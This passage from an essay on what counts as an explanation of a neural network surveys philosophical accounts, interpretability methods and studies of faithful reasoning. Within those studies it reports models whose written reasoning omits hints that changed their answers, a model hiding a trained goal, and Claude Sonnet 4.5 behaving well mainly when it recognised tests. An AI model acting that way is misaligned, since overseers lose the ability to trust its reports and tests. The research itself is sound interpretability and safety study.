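Wright and van Eck also accuse Craver of inconsistency, for saying that explanations are neither good nor bad while trying to work out what makes them good. Craver could reply that good explanations are descriptions that get the mechanism right, but they think this gives up the ontic account, since it treats explanations as descriptions. Sheredos answers that by 2014 Craver had distinguished four senses of "explanation" and applied standards of goodness only to representations. Treating good explanations as accurate descriptions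 could also be a partial concession to the ontic account, because mechanisms would then determine which descriptions succeed. Sheredos would rather ask which sense of the word helps philosophers analyse what scientists do when they succeed than argue about which sense is correct.

The philosopher Phyllis Illari had proposed a similar reconciliation in 2013. Illari argues that a good explanation of a mechanism has to fit the actual causes (an ontic standard) and make sense to the people who use it (an epistemic standard), and that neither standard is more fundamental. Illari thinks that Craver and his main opponent, William Bechtel, agree on this. The proposal is sensible, but it concerns *good* explanations, so it leaves open whether an accurate description that nobody can understand is a bad explanation or no explanation at all.

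In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, Bokulich wants to abandon the ontic account. Bokulich argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular research programme's representation of a phenomenon, and calls this view "eikonic", from the Greek word for an image. The view makes it easier to see why scientists accept several explanations of the same phenomenon, and why some of those explanations contain fictions. An engineer at the bank might represent what happened to Ana as a score of 20, and a regulator as a refusal of credit. But this is a version of the weak claim, because the program still determines why the score is 20 after the engineer has chosen to explain it. Bokulich doesn't deny this sort of thing, and points out, in a passage that Wright and van Eck quote, that someone can reject the ontic account and still hold that many explanations cite real causes.

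So neither side of this debate supports the strong claim. Wright and van Eck say that most versions of the epistemic account can easily accommodate explanation's dependence on reality. Defenders of the ontic account still have to say which part of reality is the explanation. Very many of AlexNet's 60 million weights contribute to any one of its outputs, and if the explanation is all of them, it leaves nothing out as irrelevant. If a question selects some of them, the explanation depends on an asker, at least in the modest way that the weak claim allows. Defenders of the epistemic account still have to say what turns a description into an explanation, and Wright and van Eck admit that other defenders of it often fail to do so.

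### Explainable but not understandable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply this debate to machine learning and conclude that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. Its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time on 8,977 other mammograms, and 90% of the time when it was later used in a clinic.

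Erasmus and colleagues show that the network fits each of four familiar accounts of explanation. On the oldest, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is a valid deduction with at least one law among its premises. Here the classification follows from premises that give the numbers encoding the image, every weight, the layout of the network and the rule that it outputs the most probable category. Hempel later added a statistical version, in which the premises only make the conclusion probable. This version can explain the network's accuracy, rather than a single classification, because the training procedure and the training images make that accuracy likely. On Salmon's causal account, an explanation cites the signals that pass between units. Philosophers known as the new mechanists explain a system by its parts and what they do, and a network's parts can be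 its units and layers. The explanation doesn't need to include the electronics unless there is some sign that the hardware affects the classification.

None of these accounts limits how long or complicated an explanation can be, so a deduction with a million premises still counts, as does a complicated mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues' indefeasibility thesis holds that adding complexity to an explanation doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They write, "You can explain things you cannot understand." Added complexity does make the phenomenon harder to *understand*, which depends on the person as well as the explanation.

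On their theory, interpretation is a separate task that turns one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so it gives 3 for both 3 and −3. If a user only cares about positive inputs, we can replace "it outputs the absolute value" with "it outputs the number unchanged", which is simpler and correct for those inputs. LIME does something similar for complicated networks, though usually only approximately.

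Erasmus and colleagues agree with Craver that something is an explanation because it is accurate, not because of its effect on an audience. But by "explanation" they mean what scientists write down, not the mechanism it describes. If mechanisms were explanations, every network would automatically come with one, and they think this would be irrelevant to people who call for explainable AI.

Their argument is a good reply to Páez, who held that nobody could give a traditional explanation of an opaque network. Anyone with the weights can give one. But the standard for such an explanation is low. Hempel and Oppenheim's account allows a flagpole's shadow to explain the flagpole's height. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge such problems, and they also accept that a deduction padded with irrelevant premises is still an explanation, though a worse one. If a printout of the weights meets the standard,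 an explanation can meet it and still show us little about what the network has learned.

### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a more selective notion of explanation. They argue that a trained network already contains an "ur-explanation" (from the German prefix for an origin), which is the idealised explanation of its behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures it learned in training. Researchers who explain a network are trying to recover this explanation, and they can succeed or fail.

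The definition of success is as follows. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M, over a distribution of inputs D, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i, for inputs from D

where xᵢ is the activity of the model at layer i and sᵢ is the activity that E gives for that layer. Matching outputs alone is a weaker property, which they call behavioural faithfulness.

Two explanations of the absolute-value network can both give the right output when only one gives the right intermediate steps. Suppose the network has two units in its middle layer. The first passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 otherwise, the second does the same for the input with its sign reversed, and the last layer adds the results. Given −3, the units produce 0 and 3, and the network outputs 3. One explanation is that the network squares its input and takes the square root. This gives the right output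 for every number, but for −3 it gives an intermediate value of 9, which appears nowhere in the network. Another explanation is that the network separates the positive part from the negative part and adds their sizes, which gives both the right output and the right intermediate steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the existence of ur-explanations with an argument that philosophers use to defend scientific realism. It would be a miracle if a theory kept making correct new predictions while being nowhere near the truth. They apply this argument both to networks, which predict new data well, and to researchers' explanations of networks. An explanation probably describes what the network really computes if it correctly predicts the activity at every layer and how the network responds when researchers alter that activity. The argument is safer when applied to explanations, because researchers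 can compare an explanation with the network directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the argument shows that each ur-explanation is unique, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Still, they say that the *best* explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. They quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Even methods that seem to impose no human concepts on the network involve assumptions. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few of the network's features are active at a time, and that they combine by addition.

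This admission is compatible with the definition but weakens it slightly. "Closely match" has no meaning until somebody chooses a way to measure closeness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice reflects the interpreter's values. But once somebody has chosen, the network determines how well an explanation scores.

A bigger problem is that a complete record of the network's computation matches every layer perfectly, so it gets the highest possible score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that this input gives this output. They say it usually isn't a *good* explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Faithfulness therefore has to be combined with some measure of compression. If "illuminating" means illuminating to people, then whether an explanation is good still depends on its audience.

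### Measuring an explanation by the proof it makes possible

One can reward compression without mentioning people. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible inputs, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

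Gross and colleagues worked out how the models find the largest number. A transformer has a step called attention, which sets how much weight each item in the input gets. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and then copied what they attended to. When the input is 10, 12, 20 and 15, 20 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 15 and more than 99% of the total, so the model outputs 20.

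They then used this knowledge to prove that a model's accuracy was at least some figure. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Its tightness is how close the guaranteed figure is to the true one. It is easy to make a proof short or tight if it doesn't have to be both. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation, while a proof that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires an enormous amount of computation.

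| Proof | What it uses about the mechanism | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate parts, and the fact that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention rises with the size of a number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force because of a mathematical property of these models. If a model gives the right answer for all the relevant sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it also gives the right answer for sequences that mix several other numbers. So the proof only has to check the first kind. One shortcut in the sub-cubic proof relies on the discovery that some quantities in the model barely vary. Without the shortcut, the proof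 took about as much computation but guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy.

On this approach, one explanation is better than another if it gives a tighter guarantee with a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee with a shorter proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their paper on ur-explanations, recommends this approach for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. People still choose what to prove (here, accuracy when all inputs are equally likely), but they don't judge the result.

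Some evidence supports the link with faithfulness. Several of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of a number. Among the 151 models, those for which this was closer to the truth tended to get tighter guarantees. But the relationship was loose, accounting for about 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

The main weakness is that a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network makes 100 small errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will mostly cancel and leave a total error of around 0.1. A proof that doesn't account for why they cancel has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a model separately, their guarantee became worthless for this reason, although the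 actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, so a poor guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong.

### Explanations written for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded this work, is trying to avoid the worst case. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC aims to check how a network will behave by using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposes the basic idea, a "heuristic estimator" that treats quantities as independent unless it has an argument that they are related. It would presume that the 100 errors mostly cancel.

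ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this probability by testing the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, using about three million inputs in all. If the structure instead made the three conditions always occur together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. In this sense, an explanation is whatever information about the structure leads the estimator to the right answer.

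ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, and that with it an estimator can always do at least as well as random testing. If N test runs would take about as much computing time as the estimator, its error should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the outputs ÷ N

Just stating the average could pass as an explanation. To prevent this, ARC requires an explanation to help answer questions about the network that somebody picks at random afterwards.

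ARC also requires the estimator to work by deduction. Suppose we have no useful information about a network's structure, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. A statistician would guess that the network nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator is not allowed to, because nothing it can deduce links those results to other inputs. ARC says that sampling lets us infer that *some* reason exists without learning what it is. This is a good description of the difference between explaining and predicting, a distinction Craver asked for. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimators that work in the permitted way, so this part of the account still depends on researchers' judgement.

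None of this involves a human, and ARC expects that an explanation may be "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". But the explanation still has a recipient, the estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states the principle that every mathematical expression can be adequately "explained" *to* the estimator by some argument. The estimator fills the role that the asker has in van Fraassen's theory, but anyone can measure how well an explanation works for it by comparing its estimates with the true values, without studying anybody's psychology.

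The latest published result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. An MLP is a plain neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method summarises the activity at each layer with statistics, starting with averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate how the next layer will change them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed random sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. The paper also proves that, for a certain class of networks, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width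 when the required error is small enough.

This shows that deduction from a network's structure can beat observation of its behaviour, but not yet that explanations of trained networks can. Wu and colleagues used random weights, so their networks had learned nothing, and ARC had noted that in this setting the explanation "might as well be empty". Explaining what a network learns in training is harder, and ARC's executive director, in *Returning to ARC*, makes this the main focus of six months' work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubts that a search for explanations would reliably uncover a model's hidden plans, since such plans may not affect the performance being explained. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

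### A correct explanation that nobody could follow

The brute-force proof looks like a good test of the middle claim, which rules out explanations that nobody could understand. The proof correctly derives a model's accuracy from its weights, but a person checking one operation a second would need about 4.5 million years to check it all. Erasmus and colleagues would have to call it an explanation. Most people would probably say it explains nothing, and the middle claim offers a reason why.

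The long proof is uninformative because it checks only the model's outputs and not how the model produces them, and a shorter proof can have the same fault. Imagine a tiny model that reads two numbers, each either 0 or 1, and outputs the larger. A brute-force proof that this model is correct has four lines, one for each possible pair of inputs. Anyone can follow it, but it doesn't show how the model works. The long proof would be just as uninformative to a reader who could take it in at a glance.

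A fairer test needs an explanation that describes a mechanism but is too long to follow. The cubic proof comes close, since checking its 34 million operations would take a person almost 13 months without sleep. A defender of the middle claim can reply that the explanatory part is short, because we understand that the model attends to large numbers and copies them, and the operations only confirm the details. This reply is fair for the small transformers, but it would not work for the explanations that ARC expects, which might describe real structure in a network and have no short summary. Nobody has produced such an explanation for a trained network, so the case is hypothetical.

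It is still a problem for the middle claim. Suppose a good engineer can barely follow an explanation of a network, and we add one true and relevant step at a time as the network's mechanism turns out to be more complicated than we thought. At some point the engineer will lose track. Defenders of the claim have to say that the description stopped being an explanation at that step, though it became more accurate and its relation to the network didn't change. They also have to say who counts as "someone". If an algorithm counts, ARC's explanations pass, and the claim no longer has much to do with people. If only humans count, the claim is more plausible as a standard for explanations that people will use than as a condition for being an explanation at all.

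## Useful explanations and accurate explanations

People can want an explanation of an AI system to convince them and to describe correctly how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. They took the terms from earlier researchers, but complained that many authors confused the two properties or didn't say which one they were measuring. This confusion can do harm. For example, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may find the accompanying explanation convincing and assume that it describes how the program works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in such a case.

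An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, only one of these, or neither. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's language model, Claude, solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64 and wrote out its steps. The researchers found internal activity that represented one of these steps, the square root of 64, so the written steps were apparently faithful as well as plausible. When Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model, so that explanation was plausible but unfaithful. The pneumonia model's explanation that asthma lowered a patient's risk was exactly faithful to the model, but a doctor would have found it implausible.

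Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example that includes an explanation with neither property. A program classifies a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered most. It highlights random punctuation marks when the classification is wrong and random content words, which look more sensible, when it is right. The highlighting is always unfaithful, but users who trust the program only when the highlighting looks sensible will make better decisions than they would without the highlighting.

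### What an explanation can be useful for

The invented program is useful for deciding when to rely on a model. Unlike other uses, this only requires some feature of the explanation to vary with whether the model is right.

Somebody who wants to predict what a model will do needs an explanation that implies the right outputs, though not necessarily the right steps. Anyone who wrongly believes that the absolute-value network squares its input and takes the square root will still predict every output correctly. Faithfulness matters more for correcting a model, because that requires knowing which part to change. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma effect because the score they saw was the score the model used. If they had seen only a plausible story about the model, they could have edited the wrong part and left the effect in place.

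An explanation can also satisfy people without having any connection to the model. Researchers can easily measure satisfaction by asking people about it, but it's weak evidence that an explanation will help anyone predict, correct or rely on a model.

### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a clear case in which a model's account of itself was plausible but unfaithful. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for part of the network, replacing the original units with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

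They found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combined to give 95.

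When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features active as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation doesn't match the method because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add directly through training, without a description to imitate.

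The reply is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, and a teacher would accept it from a pupil. It is wrong only as an explanation of what happened inside the model. This does not matter to a user who wants to learn arithmetic, but it could mislead one who wants to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, because carrying digits tends to produce different mistakes from combining an estimate with a last digit.

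The evidence for the parallel paths is fairly strong. The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The evidence that the model doesn't also carry the 1 is weaker. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

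### How often stated reasoning leaves out what mattered

Many current language models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Tracing every chain of thought through the network would take far too long, so researchers often introduce a known influence and check whether the text mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, Young concluded that the hint had influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought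 presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It found that 69.7% did, so in about three cases in ten the stated reasons left out a hint that had apparently changed the answer. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. The table compares this combined method with Claude Sonnet 4.

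| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into a database | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

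The methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion, mainly because a chain of thought can mention that opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. In 883 cases the combined method counted an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, while the reverse happened twice. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

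Young's results therefore don't show that stated reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. That year, Chen and colleagues used similar hints and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young got 74.8% or 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the method, but used more explicit hints and may have tested a different version of the model.

Someone who reads only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint. In a rougher count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for one of four options, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

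Mentioning a hint is also a low standard of faithfulness, because an explanation can mention the right inputs and still get the procedure wrong, as Claude's account of its addition does when it correctly mentions 6 and 9. But stated reasoning can be useful without meeting a high standard. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought may still help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the computation. To catch a model cheating, a monitor only needs the text to show signs of cheating often enough.

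### How researchers test accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. People's opinions measure plausibility, so researchers who want to measure faithfulness change something and check whether the effect is what the explanation implies.

One kind of change is to remove part of the input. If a feature attribution gives certain pixels of an image high scores, deleting those pixels should change the classifier's output more than deleting others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe two complications. First, the output may change only because an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers deal with this by retraining the classifier after each deletion,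 but then they are partly testing a different model. Second, researchers have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the test favours attribution methods that use the same filler in their own calculations.

Researchers can also suppress parts of the model itself. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues proposed that it first identifies the state as Texas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became less active, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before they measured these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Finding no effect would have been less informative,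 because other parts of a network can sometimes take over the work of a suppressed part.

Another test is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a heat map (an attribution drawn over an image) looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the network learned. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) notes that GradCAM, a popular way to make such maps, passed a test of this kind. A map that passes depends on what the network learned, but may still describe it incorrectly.

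Researchers can also plant a cause in the model and see whether an explanation reveals it, as Young did with hints. Anthropic studied a version of Claude that had learned a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's outputs during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features that represented the biases. When researchers plant the cause, they can check the explanation against a known answer, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

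Some other tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but don't endorse it. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their outputs always match. But two networks could compute an absolute value in different ways, and a faithful method should then explain them differently.

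### Do explanations help people predict a model?

To test usefulness, Colin and colleagues asked whether explanations helped people predict what an image classifier would do. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments, in each of which about 240 passed the screening. Participants went through three rounds. In each round they saw five images with the classifier's answers, usually along with heat maps that were supposed to explain them, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without any heat maps. A comparison group never saw heat maps. Colin and colleagues calculated

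usefulness = accuracy of people trained with explanations ÷ accuracy of people trained without them

and averaged it over the rounds, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier, including when the classifier was wrong. A further group saw heat maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

In the first experiment, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. GradCAM was the most useful of six attribution methods, with a score of 1.34. In the last round, people who had trained with GradCAM's explanations predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without explanations. In the second experiment, the classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. Three methods helped, but less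 than GradCAM had in the first, with scores of 1.11 to 1.13. In the third experiment, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suspected that the heat maps failed on foxes because they show where the classifier looks but not what it detects there. If the classifier uses the ears of both species, a map that highlights ears doesn't show whether it responds to their width or shape. In line with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

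The same study compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by deleting pixels. The methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful, and the overall relationship was weak or possibly negative. This doesn't show that accuracy is useless, because the comparison covers only six methods and deletion is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The heat maps that had nothing to do with the classifier scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so they didn't help people much. Colin and colleagues infer from this that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such small differences. A more cautious reading is that an explanation has to reflect the model to some extent to help people predict what the model will do, but a higher deletion score doesn't guarantee more help.

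### Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

A year earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had asked whether people can tell when a classifier is right. They showed 320 lay users an image with the classifier's label and confidence. Some users also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. Everyone had to say whether the label was correct.

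Nguyen and colleagues compared the users with an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the model's confidence passed a threshold. On photographs of everyday things, the rule was right 80.79% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw a heat map were right up to 88.77% of the time. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people know less about, the rule was right 81.14% of the time. Users did worse than the rule with the confidence alone or with heat maps, but slightly better with similar training images (82.88%).

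One of the heat maps came from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture. The program uses no information about the classifier, so its map can't faithfully explain a label. Yet across all the everyday images, including some altered to fool the classifier, the differences between this map and the two real attribution methods were not statistically significant. This result is close to a real example of a case Jacovi and Goldberg had invented, in which explanations help people without describing the model. A map of the main object can help a user check the label just by directing attention to that object.

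Similar training images were the most useful aid on everyday objects. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw them got 76.67% right, against 68.00% for those who saw GradCAM maps. Three pictures of lorikeets help a person see whether the bird in a photograph is a lorikeet, but they don't explain how a network recognised it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that standard scores for heat maps, which reward overlap with boxes that people drew around objects, barely correlated with users' accuracy.

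Both user studies involved image classifiers and mostly lay participants. Some later tests give researchers or AI agents a practical problem instead. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find out what the goal was. Some researchers now want to judge the whole field by tests like this.

### Should interpretability aim at results or at understanding?

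Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a practical problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a version that researchers can measure on current models, and trying the simplest methods first.

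The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how closely they reproduced a network's activity with few active units. The error fell but never came near zero, and the team couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for anything it wanted to do. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' units would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model has information about a particular person.

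The team's main example of success is from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's misbehaviour rate had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little else about the model, and sparse autoencoders gave no better results.

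This success still depended on a small but accurate explanation. The 8% is informative only if the pattern represented the model's recognition of a test. If subtracting the pattern had just disrupted the model, the misbehaviour might not be evidence of how the model acts outside tests. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a "core difficulty" of this kind of work.

Leo Gao (2025) defends full understanding as the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares pursuing full understanding to using a debugger. A programmer who prints a few values at a time learns a little from each attempt, while one who opens a debugger may suddenly notice several false assumptions. Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to stay useful as models change. Future models will probably be very different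 from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao thinks that researchers can measure progress towards understanding without a practical task. For example, they can predict a feature's activity from a written explanation of it, put the predictions into the network, and check whether the network performs as well as before. They can also replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values. By the strictest measures available, every existing method scores zero, which Gao takes as a reason to keep improving the methods. A well-known circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did so by training new models to have fewer connections, so it is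 unclear how far the result applies to models already in use.

One reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. Looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't solve the problem, because one would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another reader defended Gao's goal, arguing that developers who use a detector to decide how to train a model may end up with a model that evades the detector, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

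*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that both positions are partly right but incomplete, and credits the pragmatic one with tying research to actual behaviour and data.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind accepts any prediction that could turn out false as the practical task, and Gao's measures are predictions of that kind. The two sides differ mainly over how to treat an explanation that passes such tests but has no application yet. Success at a task is good evidence that an explanation is accurate only if a false explanation would probably have failed. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, heat maps that did not depend on the classifier helped users about as much as real ones, so users' success was no evidence that the real ones were accurate.

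### Descriptions that read well

A method from 2026 makes this problem more pressing, because it produces explanations in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes. The researchers score the reconstruction instead:

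score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the activity)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activity every time scores 0. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the passages the model was reading.

The descriptions have been useful for correcting a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, in one case before the prompt contained any obvious clue. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. But the descriptions also contain many false statements,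 such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests how much the descriptions depend on Claude's summaries. The researchers trained one pair of models in the usual way and another on summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After further training, the first pair had a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the second 0.68. But only 7.6% of the first pair's claims about the text were true, down from 21% earlier in training, and only 0.7% of the second pair's were. So a good reconstruction score does not indicate that a description is true.

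Part of the reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. A pair trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67, so the rest of the description may add little to the reconstruction.

The experiment used one fairly old model with 7 billion weights and a small set of training texts. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, although its reconstruction score was lower (0.61). In that version, 64% of the claims about themes and 24% of the claims about details were true. The training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary that demanded the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions early in training. A claim that is false about the text could still, in principle, be true of the model's internal activity.

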